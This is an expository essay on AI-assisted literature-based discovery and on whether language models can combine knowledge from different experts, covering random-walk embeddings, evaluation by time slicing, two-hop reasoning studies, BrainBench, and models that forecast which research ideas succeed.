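The embeddings don't account for who wrote the abstracts. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, argue that this omission matters because a discovery usually needs a person who knows about both the material and the property.

They built a network of papers, their authors, and the materials and properties the papers mention, then simulated random walks through it. Each walk starts from a property such as ferroelectricity, a reversible electric polarisation useful in sensors. The program picks a random paper that mentions the property, then a random author or material from that paper, then another paper with the same author or material, and so on. A walk might go from ferroelectricity to one of its researchers, then to a material she had studied for a different reason. This imitates how she might come to wonder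 whether that material is ferroelectric. If two literatures share no authors, a walk will rarely cross between them.

Sourati and Evans treated each walk as a sentence, removed the authors' names, and trained embeddings on what remained. Using the same 1.5 million papers as Tshitoyan and colleagues and a cut-off of 2001, they predicted 50 materials for each of three properties and checked them against papers up to 2018. Their precision, the share of predictions that later appeared in print, averaged about twice that of the word embeddings. When they predicted which existing drugs might treat each of 100 diseases, their precision was 43 per cent higher.

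In a test with a cut-off of 2020, between 36 and 38 per cent of the COVID-19 treatments they suggested entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10 per cent for a model based on text alone. One suggestion was the hormone progesterone, which the walks reached through papers on immunology, sex differences in disease and the female reproductive system. Doctors later began two trials based on similar reasoning.

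Author information accounts for only part of the improvement. In the materials tests, a version of the walks that ignored authors still did substantially better than the word embeddings. Sourati and Evans suspect that vague words in titles and abstracts had made the earlier model less accurate. Author information helped most when there was little research on a property. The method worked best for diseases whose drugs already appeared often in the literature, so it probably helps less with neglected diseases.

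The same network can predict who will make a discovery. Of the 50 authors it ranked highest for thermoelectric materials, an average of 40 per cent published a new one within a year, and the figure was the same for ferroelectric materials. This suggests that most discoveries in the near future will come from people who already know about both the property and the material. Sourati and Evans acknowledge that a model that predicts these discoveries could be used to scoop other scientists. It could also save time, but it wouldn't find anything the specialists had missed.

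### Looking where scientists don't

Sourati and Evans then used the model to look for what they call "alien" hypotheses, which scientists were unlikely to reach. Their program scores each material on its plausibility, measured by how similar its word embedding is to that of the property, and on its distance from the property in the network of papers and authors. A setting called beta, which runs from −1 to 1, controls how the program combines the two scores. Negative values favour materials that are close to the scientists studying the property, and positive values favour materials that are far from them. The program uses only plausibility at 0 and only distance at −1 or 1.

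As beta rose, fewer of the hypotheses appeared in later papers, and for most properties those that did appear took longer. Sourati and Evans wanted this, but it meant they couldn't check the rest against later papers. For about 45 per cent of the properties, they could instead score hypotheses with established models. These models calculated power factors for thermoelectrics, for example, and for diseases they measured how close a drug's targets were to the disease in a network of interacting proteins. The average scores stayed high until beta reached about 0.4, well past the point where the rate of later publication dropped, and over part of that range they were higher than the average for published discoveries. The best values of beta were usually between 0.2 and 0.3.

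If these scores are right, scientists are concentrating on familiar materials and missing better ones, as Swanson would have expected. But a theoretical score is much weaker evidence than an experiment. Calculated power factors had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with measured ones in the comparison by Tshitoyan and colleagues, and closeness in a protein network does not show that a drug works in patients. Scientists may also avoid some materials for reasons the scores leave out, such as cost, toxicity or the difficulty of making them. Someone would have to make and test a representative sample of the alien materials to find out how many are real opportunities.

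### What the tests measure

Most developers of literature-based discovery tools have used a simpler test than time slicing. They check whether a new program can rediscover Swanson's examples, for example by giving it papers from before 1986 and seeing whether it connects fish oil with Raynaud's. *Large-Scale Validation of Hypothesis Generation Systems via Candidate Ranking* (2018) observes that these efforts always rediscover some of the findings. If every program passes, we can't use the test to tell which ones are good.

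Passing is easy partly because the developers know the answer and can adjust the program until it appears. The test also checks only whether the answer is in the output, so a program that lists fish oil with 999 worthless suggestions can still pass. Thilakaratne and colleagues add that success on one example may not carry over to another. Arrowsmith reproduced some of Swanson's discoveries but failed to find the links between arginine and somatomedin C, another of his own cases.

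Time slicing avoids these problems. It assesses the whole list of predictions, works for any number of starting points, and doesn't require anyone to know the answers in advance. But it compares predictions with what scientists later published, which can be quite different from what is true.

Two hypothetical programs each propose 50 compounds. The first picks compounds from a fashionable family. Over the next five years, scientists study 30 of them and find that 6 work. None of the other 20 would have worked. The second program picks neglected compounds. Scientists study only 5 and find that 3 work, but 22 of the other 45 would have worked too. Time slicing counts the compounds that scientists went on to study, so it gives the first program 60 per cent and the second 10 per cent. Yet only 12 per cent of the first program's compounds work, compared with 50 per cent of the second's.

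The published tests have the same weakness. Tshitoyan and colleagues counted a compound as a success once it appeared in print with a thermoelectric keyword, whether or not it performed well, though they note that abstracts tend to emphasise positive findings. Sourati and Evans counted a COVID-19 drug as a success if it entered a trial. Hydroxychloroquine was a success by that standard because it entered many trials, but the large ones found that it did not help patients in hospital.

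Time slicing is therefore a suitable test of whether a tool can predict what specialists will do next, but a poor test of whether it can exceed them, because a correct idea that nobody pursues counts as a failure. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026), which tests hypotheses from language models against later papers, similarly notes that a very novel hypothesis with few later matches may be ahead of its field.

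### Who used these tools

Biomedical researchers were slow to take up Swanson's work, and few practising scientists have used the tools that followed. In 2010, *EpiphaNet*, which introduced another such tool, reported that very few studies had looked at scientists using these systems. Its own evaluation had two users, a domain expert and an advanced undergraduate, according to Thilakaratne and colleagues. They found that developers still rarely tested their systems on users in 2019.

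Smalheiser and colleagues, who build such tools, count roughly 25 specific hypotheses in the more than 1,900 publications that mention literature-based discovery. These hypotheses came from their own group and a few others. Specialists in the technique did most of the published analyses. Several independent biomedical researchers used Arrowsmith for questions related to their laboratory work, but no tool became part of scientists' daily routine the way Google Scholar did.

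They suggest several reasons. Finding a new hypothesis is harder than finding a paper, and many of the tools are slow or don't explain why a suggestion is attractive. Developers mostly present their work to other developers, and biomedical courses don't teach students to search for hypotheses systematically. Another, simpler reason may be that most laboratories already have more ideas than they can test, so a list of several hundred more is not much use unless the best are near the top.

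### What language models changed

Large language models make these tools easier to use, since a scientist can ask a question in ordinary words and get an explanation with the answer. They can also detect negation, the direction of a relationship, and how cautiously a claim is worded. Methods based on shared words miss these details, and relation extraction often does too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that literature-based discovery should work with claims and evidence instead of relying only on which words occur together, and language models make this much more practical.

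*SKiM-GPT* (Freeman, Millikin and colleagues, 2025) adds a language model to the older methods. It searches for terms that occur together to propose A–B–C chains, then has the model evaluate the resulting hypotheses. The model is added because the older systems find statistical associations, which may not be biological relations. This evaluation also addresses the old problem of too many bridging terms, but the user then depends on the model's judgement about which chains to keep.

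Other researchers ask a language model for hypotheses directly, which makes time slicing harder. Tshitoyan and colleagues could train a new model on abstracts from before 2001, but a language model has usually been trained on the literature up to its own cut-off date. If it proposes a discovery from before then, it may be reproducing its training data. *BioDisco* (2025) therefore allows for the June 2024 knowledge cut-off of GPT-4.1, the model it mostly uses. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* likewise checks hypotheses against papers published after the model's training, and in one case the matching paper appeared 15 months after the last one available to the system. A test window of a year or two favours ideas that other scientists were already working on, and would have missed some of Tshitoyan and colleagues' successes, which took eight or nine years to be confirmed.

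Laboratory tests avoid the wait. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, researchers asked GPT-4 to propose drug combinations for breast cancer, then tested them. Of the first 12 combinations, 3 had higher synergy scores than the positive controls, according to a review, *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*. Synergy means that drugs have a greater effect together than their separate effects would predict. In a second round, 3 of 4 combinations showed some synergy, a lower bar than beating the controls.

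These results concern the drugs themselves, so they don't depend on what other scientists chose to study. But they don't show how many good combinations a cancer specialist would have found in the same number of attempts. According to the review, comparisons between hypotheses from AI and experts are still limited.

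## Simulated specialists: when a model outperforms everyone it learned from

Comparing a model with the scientists it learned from is hard because nobody has a full record of what each scientist knows or what the model learned from each text. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using simulated experts. They gave each expert a set of true and false beliefs, generated text from those beliefs, trained a language model on all of the text, and tested it on questions whose answers they had fixed in advance.

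Transcendence means that a model scores higher on a test than every source it learned to imitate. The term comes from *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which trained models on transcripts of chess games and found that a model could sometimes play better than everyone in them. One model trained on games by players rated 1000 reached a rating of 1500.

Formally, suppose there are k experts, f1 to fk, and a reward for each answer, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. R(f) is the average reward f earns on the test. The model, h, learns to imitate the experts' combined writing, so each expert has more influence on the questions they write more about. The model achieves transcendence if R(h) > max R(fi), meaning that its average reward is higher than the best expert's.

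The model is compared with the best individual, so it need not beat a panel or a team. In the invented exam on corrosion and soil, even the model that combined nothing would achieve transcendence, because it beat each specialist. Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways to achieve transcendence, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. Only skill generalization requires a model to combine what different experts know.

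The experiments use a knowledge graph, a network in which each point is an entity, such as a person or a country, and each link is a fact about two entities. Its structure comes from a graph of real facts, but a language model replaced the names with fictional ones so that no model could have already been trained on the facts. The graph has about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. An expert's false beliefs are facts with one entity swapped for another of the same type, such as the wrong country.

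### Averaging out errors

Skill denoising averages out the experts' errors. It requires that all the experts write about the same questions, that the test stay within those questions, and that the experts' errors be unrelated. In one experiment, 100 experts each knew a random fifth of the facts and were wrong about the rest. On a typical question, about 20 experts would have the right answer, while the other 80 would be spread over many wrong ones. A small model, GPT-2, learned from them and got more than 80 per cent of the questions right.

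This depended on a setting called temperature. A language model gives each possible answer a probability. At a temperature of 1, it picks answers in proportion to those probabilities, and its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most probable answer, much like holding a vote. Voting doesn't correct a mistake that most voters share, so if most of a field believes a false result, the model will repeat it.

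### Following whoever knows the subject

People outside a subject often share the same misconceptions. In skill selection, the model avoids these by answering each question as experts in that subject would. Nobody tells the model who the experts are, so skill selection works only if experts write more about their own subject than outsiders do.

Suppose a corrosion engineer and a soil scientist each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in their own subject and 30 per cent in the other. On a test divided equally between the subjects, each specialist scores 60 per cent. A model trained on their writing gives each answer as often as it appears in that writing. If four fifths of the text on each subject comes from the specialist in that subject, the model scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 per cent. If only half of it does, the model scores 60 per cent, the same as either specialist.

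Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, a and b, transcendence is possible only if the expert who knows more about a question tends to write more about it. Formally, the difference between the experts' expected rewards on each question, r(a) − r(b), is multiplied by the difference between their shares of the text, g(a) − g(b), and the average of this product over the test must be greater than zero.

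On any question, the model's reward exceeds a's by g(b) × (r(b) − r(a)), so the model beats a only if this is positive on average. Likewise, it beats b only if g(a) × (r(a) − r(b)) is positive on average. Adding the two averages gives the condition and shows that it is necessary. It is not sufficient, because the sum can be positive when one of the averages is negative. In the last row below, the condition holds and the model still loses.

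| Who wrote the text | Average product | Best expert | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each specialist wrote four fifths of the text on their own subject | 0.36 | 60% | 78% |
| Each specialist wrote half | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| One expert, right 90% of the time in both subjects, wrote four fifths of everything; the other is right 30% of the time | 0.36 | 90% | 78% |

These figures assume a temperature of 1. If each expert always gives the same answer to a given question, a model that picks the most common answer would follow the specialist every time in the first case and score 90 per cent. It would also score 90 per cent in the last case, but that only matches the better expert's score.

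In the selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and made each expert more accurate in some than in others. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts. The model was less accurate when experts wrote more often about areas they knew badly. An expert who was right about 10 per cent of an area would write down 10 per cent of their beliefs about it under the strictest setting and 28 per cent under the loosest.

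Journals enforce something like the strict setting, since a soil scientist would struggle to publish a paper on pipe coatings. But a model that learns about nutrition from the open internet will learn a lot of it from people who know very little about the subject.

### Questions that no expert could answer

In skill generalization, the test uses only questions that never appear in the training text and that no single expert can answer. Abreu and colleagues used two-hop questions, which require joining two facts through an unstated middle term, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. If one expert knows who wrote the film and another knows which award that person won, neither can answer alone.

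They argue that a model might manage this because composing facts can be simpler than memorising the answers. A model that memorises must store every two-hop answer, while a model that composes needs only the single facts, plus a fixed amount of storage for the procedure that looks up one fact and then another. An entity with five facts leading to it and four leading from it gives 20 two-hop facts from 9 single ones, so composing soon becomes the simpler solution. If training favours simple solutions, the model will learn to compose from the two-hop facts that individual experts know, and the same procedure will then work for combining facts from different experts.

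To test this, they trained the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on paragraphs of single facts and on up to 80,000 two-hop facts, each within one expert's area. They then asked it about roughly 65,000 two-hop facts that spanned two areas. The model got 34 per cent right, against a baseline of 20 per cent for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common entity of the right type. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-hop facts in training. Varying the phrasing of the single-fact paragraphs raised accuracy to 37 per cent, but doing the same for the two-hop sentences made no difference.

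The model combined knowledge from different experts, but not very well. It knew the single facts almost perfectly and still missed about two thirds of the questions. The simplicity argument predicts a better result. The training set had 25,500 more two-hop facts than the whole graph had single facts, so training should have favoured memorising only if composing added more fixed complexity than storing 25,500 facts. Either composing adds that much complexity or training doesn't favour simplicity as strictly as the argument assumes.

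Accuracy rose to over 60 per cent when the model could use chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer, in this case the middle term. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization into selection. The model first writes the screenwriter's name, which one expert supplied, and then the award that person won, which another expert supplied. At each step, it only has to follow the expert who knew the answer. Something similar happens in a team, where the soil scientist can mention the salt and the engineer can say what it does to pipes.

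The question still specifies which links to follow, from the film it names to a screenwriter and then to an award. Swanson had no such question and had to find out that blood viscosity was worth following from fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome. A two-hop test doesn't measure the ability to find such a link.

### Joining facts without writing them out

Abreu and colleagues tested their model on fictional facts. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts about real people, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the singer is Stevie Wonder. They tested whether referring to him by his song strengthened the model's internal recall of him, and whether stronger recall made the model use what it knew about his mother. On average, they found substantial evidence for the first step but only moderate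 evidence for the second. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

A correct answer about a famous singer might also come from a web page that states it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out by training four models, including GPT-4o, on fictional facts. One document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data also included two-hop answers about 450 other couples. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, the models did well if they could write out the steps, but no better than chance if they had to answer immediately, even though they recalled the single facts perfectly.

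The models could combine the two facts without writing out their reasoning if both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues suggest that models more easily combine knowledge that people have already put together. This makes a model less likely to find undiscovered public knowledge without writing out its reasoning, because the relevant findings are usually in separate documents.

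Another of their experiments had a better result. They taught a model that a fictional person's favourite programming language was, for example, Scala, and then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had to combine the new fact with one from its original training, and it answered correctly about 20 per cent of the time without writing any steps. It had learned only about 65 per cent of the facts needed from its original training, so it correctly answered a little under a third of the questions for which it had the necessary facts.

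Balesni and colleagues think the trouble is that the model learns to use the middle term in two different ways. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but when it learns where Hay was born, it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. The internal form that suits one use may not suit the other. Writing the name down solves this because the model then reads it back as an input.

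*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) found evidence for a similar explanation by training an eight-layer network on symbols instead of words. The network learned to combine two facts if the second had appeared as the second half of a two-hop example in training, even if the first had never appeared in one. It always failed if the second fact had appeared only on its own. The lower layers identified the middle term correctly. But when the network learned single facts, the lower layers had found the whole answer, so the upper layers had learned to pass on an answer rather than look up another fact.

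They then had the upper and lower layers share parameters and passed the intermediate result through them a second time. This network generalised in all the tests, so the failure may come from the standard design of language models rather than from learning by imitation itself. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, also describes a model's fixed number of layers as a limit on multi-step reasoning that the model does not write out.

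Better training text helps only partly. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, an employer, a friend and an enemy. Models that answered 97 per cent of single-fact questions correctly scored about 1 per cent on questions that combined two facts, such as when somebody's friend was born. Adding training text that combined facts in this way raised accuracy to up to 76 per cent for people who appeared in that text, even on new questions. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 per cent in all nine formats the researchers tried.

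This may partly explain Abreu and colleagues' success. Their training text included two-hop facts from every expert's area, so many of the facts in the cross-expert questions had probably already appeared in a chain within one area. Scientific papers contain such chains too, because authors use one another's findings in their arguments. If these results carry over to real text, a model will have the most trouble with findings that their discoverers reported once and nobody built on, which people also tend to miss.

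Much larger models do better. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could join real facts that each could recall, with written reasoning switched off. Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, which anyone can download, joined two facts between 37 and 64 per cent of the time, but chains of four or more at most 12 per cent of the time. When the facts were in the prompt, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, the models joined two facts every time.

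Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't always work. The same models could name a point two steps away in a random network only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that models tend to guess when the prompt includes distracting premises. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters and general training on a trillion tokens (pieces of words) barely beat guessing on a question about birth years stated in seven short sentences.

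Still, a scientist can avoid most of these problems by searching for both papers, putting them in the prompt and letting the model write out its reasoning. Models can then handle quite long chains. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86.9 per cent of questions that needed three linked facts, and that a much smaller model trained on chains of neuroscience facts answered 90.7 per cent. But the questions were multiple-choice, and because they came from a single textbook, they did not require knowledge from different specialists.

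Models can also learn something new from scattered text without linking facts in a chain. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained a model on documents that each gave the distance between an unnamed city and a known one. The model could then identify the city as Paris without writing out any steps. Other models, trained on pairs of numbers, could write the function that linked them, such as 3x + 2, as code. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models learning complex structures.

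*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes this as induction, because the model infers a common pattern from many observations. Induction might help with a scientific question when hundreds of papers each contain a little relevant evidence. In Swanson's cases, however, each link between magnesium and migraine depended on combining particular findings about two different things.

### Patel's question

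These experiments bear on a question that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has asked AI researchers. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes him asking why models that have memorised most of human knowledge have not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argues that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the question, had joked in 2023 that models had made such connections and we hadn't asked them. By 2025 Cowen was less sure, and Patel said he had heard no good answers.

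The two-hop results suggest that Cowen's joke was partly right. A model can have learned both facts and still not reach the conclusion until a question leads it to write down the term that links them. In Patel's example, someone would have to ask about that symptom, and a person who knew to ask would already have done part of the reasoning.

Gwern Branwen, in *LLM Daydreaming*, points to two other differences between models and researchers. A model's parameters are usually frozen once training ends, so it cannot learn from its own attempts. He compares this to amnesia that stops people from forming new memories, and knows of nobody with that condition who made a major original contribution. Models also do nothing between prompts, whereas people keep thinking about their problems and sometimes have an idea while doing something else.

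Gwern's proposed remedy is a background program that picks two concepts at random and asks a model to look for a non-obvious connection between them. A second prompt has a model score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The best ideas go back into the store, where the program can combine them with others. Almost all combinations are worthless, so the search would be expensive. Gwern's rough upper limit is 20 times the usual cost of using a model, and he expects few users to pay that.

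The scoring may be a bigger problem than the cost. If one pair in 100,000 contains a useful connection, and the scoring step approves every useful pair along with 1 per cent of the rest, it would approve about 1,000 useless pairs for each useful one. Gwern assumes that judging ideas is easier than having them. That is true of puns, one of his examples, but less true in medicine, where even controlled trials did not fully settle the arguments about fish oil and magnesium. He also asks whether the ideas would need outside review, since a search for high scores can turn up ideas that score well without being good.

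Goedecke, a software engineer who blogs about AI, considers whether models have made no discoveries because they can't do physical experiments, but objects that this would not explain why they haven't produced new mathematics. He also suggests that nobody had yet built the right software around the models for making discoveries, as companies had for programming.

Patel may also overestimate people in his comparison. His moderately intelligent person with a perfect memory doesn't exist. The nearest real example is probably Swanson, who looked for such connections and published only a handful, none of them a simple cure.

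The premise of the question has also weakened since 2025, partly because some systems now apply methods from physics and mathematics to other fields. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, reports that many discoveries seem on the surface to have come from generic prompts, with no expertise about the problem built in. It also warns that progress may look faster in some fields because discoveries there are easier to track, and slower in others because companies keep results confidential. People may never agree on when Patel got his discovery, since RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) expects experts to have trouble agreeing on what counts as one.

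### New skills and new concepts

All three forms of transcendence start from what the experts already know. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", and it covers only models that learn by imitation. Companies now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A model can learn techniques this way that nobody demonstrated, much as chess programs have become stronger than any human by playing against themselves. But this requires a way to score the attempts, which is easier for chess or a mathematical proof than for a theory about migraine.

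Developing new concepts is a harder problem. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that systems trained to predict data become very good at working within existing concepts, while a new paradigm replaces those concepts with simpler ones. It gives the example of William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London and found that they were more common at low elevations. He thought bad air collected there, but low-lying districts were also closer to the contaminated Thames. The essay argues that an AI trained on his records might have found subtler correlations but would not have found the cause, because the records were organised around air.

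This is a good argument against training on Farr's records alone, but a weaker one against a model that reads across fields. The physician John Snow had argued in print in 1849 that cholera spread through water. A model trained on both men's work would have had the right concept, but would have needed to judge which explanation fitted the deaths better. The essay also says that Darwin took ideas from Charles Lyell's geology and Thomas Malthus's economics, so recombination supplied some of the material for at least one new paradigm.

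Einstein is a better example for the essay's case. Hendrik Lorentz had explained the behaviour of light by assuming that objects shrink as they move through the ether, an invisible medium thought to carry light waves. Einstein's theory of special relativity needed no ether. At first the two theories explained the known data about equally well, so training a model only to predict measurements would have done little to favour Einstein's. The advantages of his theory became clear later, from consequences such as the equivalence of mass and energy.

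Krishnan makes the related point in *Epicycles All The Way Down* that many different rules could have produced any given pattern, so a language model needs a further constraint to settle on the shortest and truest one. Abreu and colleagues use a preference for simplicity as that constraint, which got the model to 34 per cent in their experiment.

Treutlein and colleagues' models found hidden rules, but the rules could be expressed in terms the models already had, such as the name Paris or a line of code. The Automated Mathematician, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to discover mathematical concepts, had a similar limit. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers, but according to the Asimov Press essay, many of its concepts were already implicit in the way it represented mathematics.

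Swanson's connections required no new concepts. Researchers already had words for fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome. A model could become very good at finding such links without ever producing a theory like Einstein's.

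## Tests with known answers: predicting results and choosing distant inspirations

Abreu and colleagues could check every answer because they had invented both the experts and the facts. Researchers can do something similar with real science by hiding a published result and testing whether a model can work it out. Some of these benchmarks compare how well specialists and models predict the same results. Others test whether a model can find the distant paper that a discovery drew on, which is closer to combining knowledge across fields.

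### BrainBench

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) compared models with neuroscientists on a benchmark called BrainBench. Neuroscientists wrote false versions of abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases", but kept the background and methods the same. The task was to pick the real abstract in each of 200 pairs, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

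Of the 202 neuroscientists who took part, 171 passed the researchers' checks. Luo and colleagues report that these 171 had worked in neuroscience for an average of 10.1 years and included 51 doctoral students, 43 postdoctoral researchers and 43 faculty or academic staff. Each person judged nine pairs, six from the main set of 200 and three from an extra set written by GPT-4. The researchers discarded answers about studies that a participant recognised.

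The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as each model's choice, rather than asking the model to answer in words. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. To calculate it, they averaged the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each successive piece of a word, reversed the sign and took the exponential. A text would have a perplexity of 4 if the model gave every piece a probability of one quarter.

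The 15 models averaged 81.4 per cent accuracy and the neuroscientists 63.4 per cent. Every model beat the human average, including those with only 7 billion parameters. Human accuracy rose to 66.2 per cent when the researchers counted only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the abstract in question.

These scores are outdated because the models came from families such as Llama 2 and Falcon, which were released in 2023 or earlier. The same test wouldn't reliably measure newer models, because they have probably been trained on the 2023 abstracts.

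Luo and colleagues checked whether their own models had memorised the answers. They compared how well a model predicted each text, measured by perplexity, with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. If a model predicts a text well even though the text is hard to compress, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, scientific papers known to be in a model's training data gave much the same results as papers that were not, so the check can detect memorisation of a famous speech but may miss a paper that appeared only once in the training data.

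Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the earlier abstracts were more likely to have circulated as preprints. The researchers also trained small models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, which could not have included the answers. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, scored 63 per cent, and one with 774 million scored 72 per cent.

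In another test, the researchers gave the models only the sentences that contained the altered results, and accuracy fell sharply. It fell less when they replaced the surrounding sentences with ones from other abstracts in the same subfield, so general neuroscience context helped somewhat, but the models were also using the background and methods of the particular study. Luo and colleagues describe this as integrating information. However, the information they removed was all in one abstract, so the test doesn't show that the models combined findings from different fields.

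### Joining, coverage or averaging

A model could beat the neuroscientists by combining findings that no one person knows all of, by covering more of neuroscience than any of them, or by averaging out the errors in what it has read. Abreu and colleagues would call these skill generalization, skill selection and skill denoising, respectively.

The small models are evidence against one version of the first explanation. A model trained only on neuroscience papers outscored the experts, so it didn't need knowledge from other fields. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained the same small models on neuroscience papers with the letters in reverse order. These models did as well as those trained on the normal text. The researchers conclude that language models are general learners of patterns, which would fit a model that had learned how neuroscience results usually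 turn out. The result doesn't rule out joining, because a reversed paper contains the same facts as the original.

Neuroscience also ranges from molecules to behaviour, so a model trained only on neuroscience could still be combining subfields. Luo and colleagues suggest changing the training data, for example by adding psychology, to see how the score changes. Researchers could test for combining subfields in the same way, by training one small model on cellular papers plus unrelated text and another on the same cellular papers plus behavioural ones. If the second model did better on cellular abstracts, the behavioural papers must have helped it with questions from a field that both models were trained on.

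The evidence on coverage is weak because few participants may have been specialists in what they were judging. The top fifth by self-rated expertise included people who rated themselves only about 50 on a scale of 1 to 100. Someone who studies the same brain region with the same technique might score well above 66.2 per cent.

The human score is the average for individuals, and a panel could do better. If each person were right 63.4 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote of five people would be right 74 per cent of the time. A vote of eleven would be right 82 per cent of the time, about the same as the models. A real panel would gain less, because most of its members are likely to misjudge the same surprising results.

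### Predicting which AI idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models and a panel of researchers descriptions of two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training. The models and researchers then predicted which idea had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper that compared them.

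Their system combined a version of GPT-4.1, which they had trained further on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and their outcomes, with a program that searched for related papers and summarised them. Each of the 1,585 pairs in the test set had at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, and the search program could not retrieve later papers. The system was right 77 per cent of the time.

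For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues used 45 pairs from natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. They recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, and 68 per cent had published on their topic. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes per answer. The groups' majority votes were right on 48.9 per cent of the pairs, compared with 64.4 per cent for the system.

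Averaging these experts' opinions would not have been enough, since their majority did no better than chance. But the test had only 45 pairs, of which the system got 29 right and the panels 22, so each score has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

Wen and colleagues also took the best-performing expert on each topic, and together these five people scored 60 per cent, only two pairs behind the system. They call this a ceiling for human performance, but it is hard to interpret because they chose the experts by their scores on the same questions. If five people each flipped a coin for nine pairs, the luckiest would get about 69 per cent on average. The 60 per cent could therefore be luck, and we can't tell from it how a specialist chosen in advance would do.

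The system's advantage seems to have come mainly from practice. Before the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent, and other leading models of the time did little better. The models saw each pair in both orders and had to answer correctly both times, so guessing at random each time would score 25 per cent. Training on 6,000 outcomes raised GPT-4.1's score to 77 per cent. The human experts had no such practice. An interesting follow-up would test them after they had studied a few hundred past pairs with the results.

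The same training helped a weaker model much less. It raised the score of GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended in 2021, only from 45 to 53.7 per cent, so knowledge of recent research or general ability probably mattered too. Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before each prediction gave only 48 per cent. Wen and colleagues suspect that this reasoning, which the model had produced itself, was poor. The successful version learned to go straight from two descriptions to an answer, so we can't check whether it combined findings to get there. All the ideas also came from AI research, so the questions did not require knowledge from distant fields.

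Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, provide more recent evidence that practice matters. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on most of them. It got 77.1 per cent of the test pairs right. GPT-5, a far more capable general model, got 61.1 per cent, even though it may well have trained on papers that reported some of these results. A version of the smaller model trained to explain its predictions got 71.35 per cent.

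The main test is easier than predicting the future, because the training and test ideas came from the same leaderboards and the same years. A model could do well by learning which kinds of method were winning at the time. Mule and colleagues therefore tested the model on papers from 2024 onwards in other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, and report that the skill carried over. But they emphasise the comparison with GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, rather than one with researchers. Comparable scores for models released in 2026 do not seem to be available.

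### A specialist, a panel and a model

To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to give each question to the model, a panel and the best specialist on that question. They would have to choose the specialists in advance, based on their publications or their scores on other questions. The panel should include people from every relevant field, who answer separately and state their confidence so that researchers can give more weight to those who are sure.

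If the model beat the average participant but not the specialists, its advantage could simply come from covering more fields. If it beat the specialists but only matched the panel, averaging could plausibly explain the result. If it beat both, the researchers would still need to compare questions that require one field with questions that require two. A larger lead on the two-field questions would be good evidence that the model was combining knowledge from both fields. If the lead was the same on both types of question, the model might just be better practised at predicting results, as Wen and colleagues' system was.

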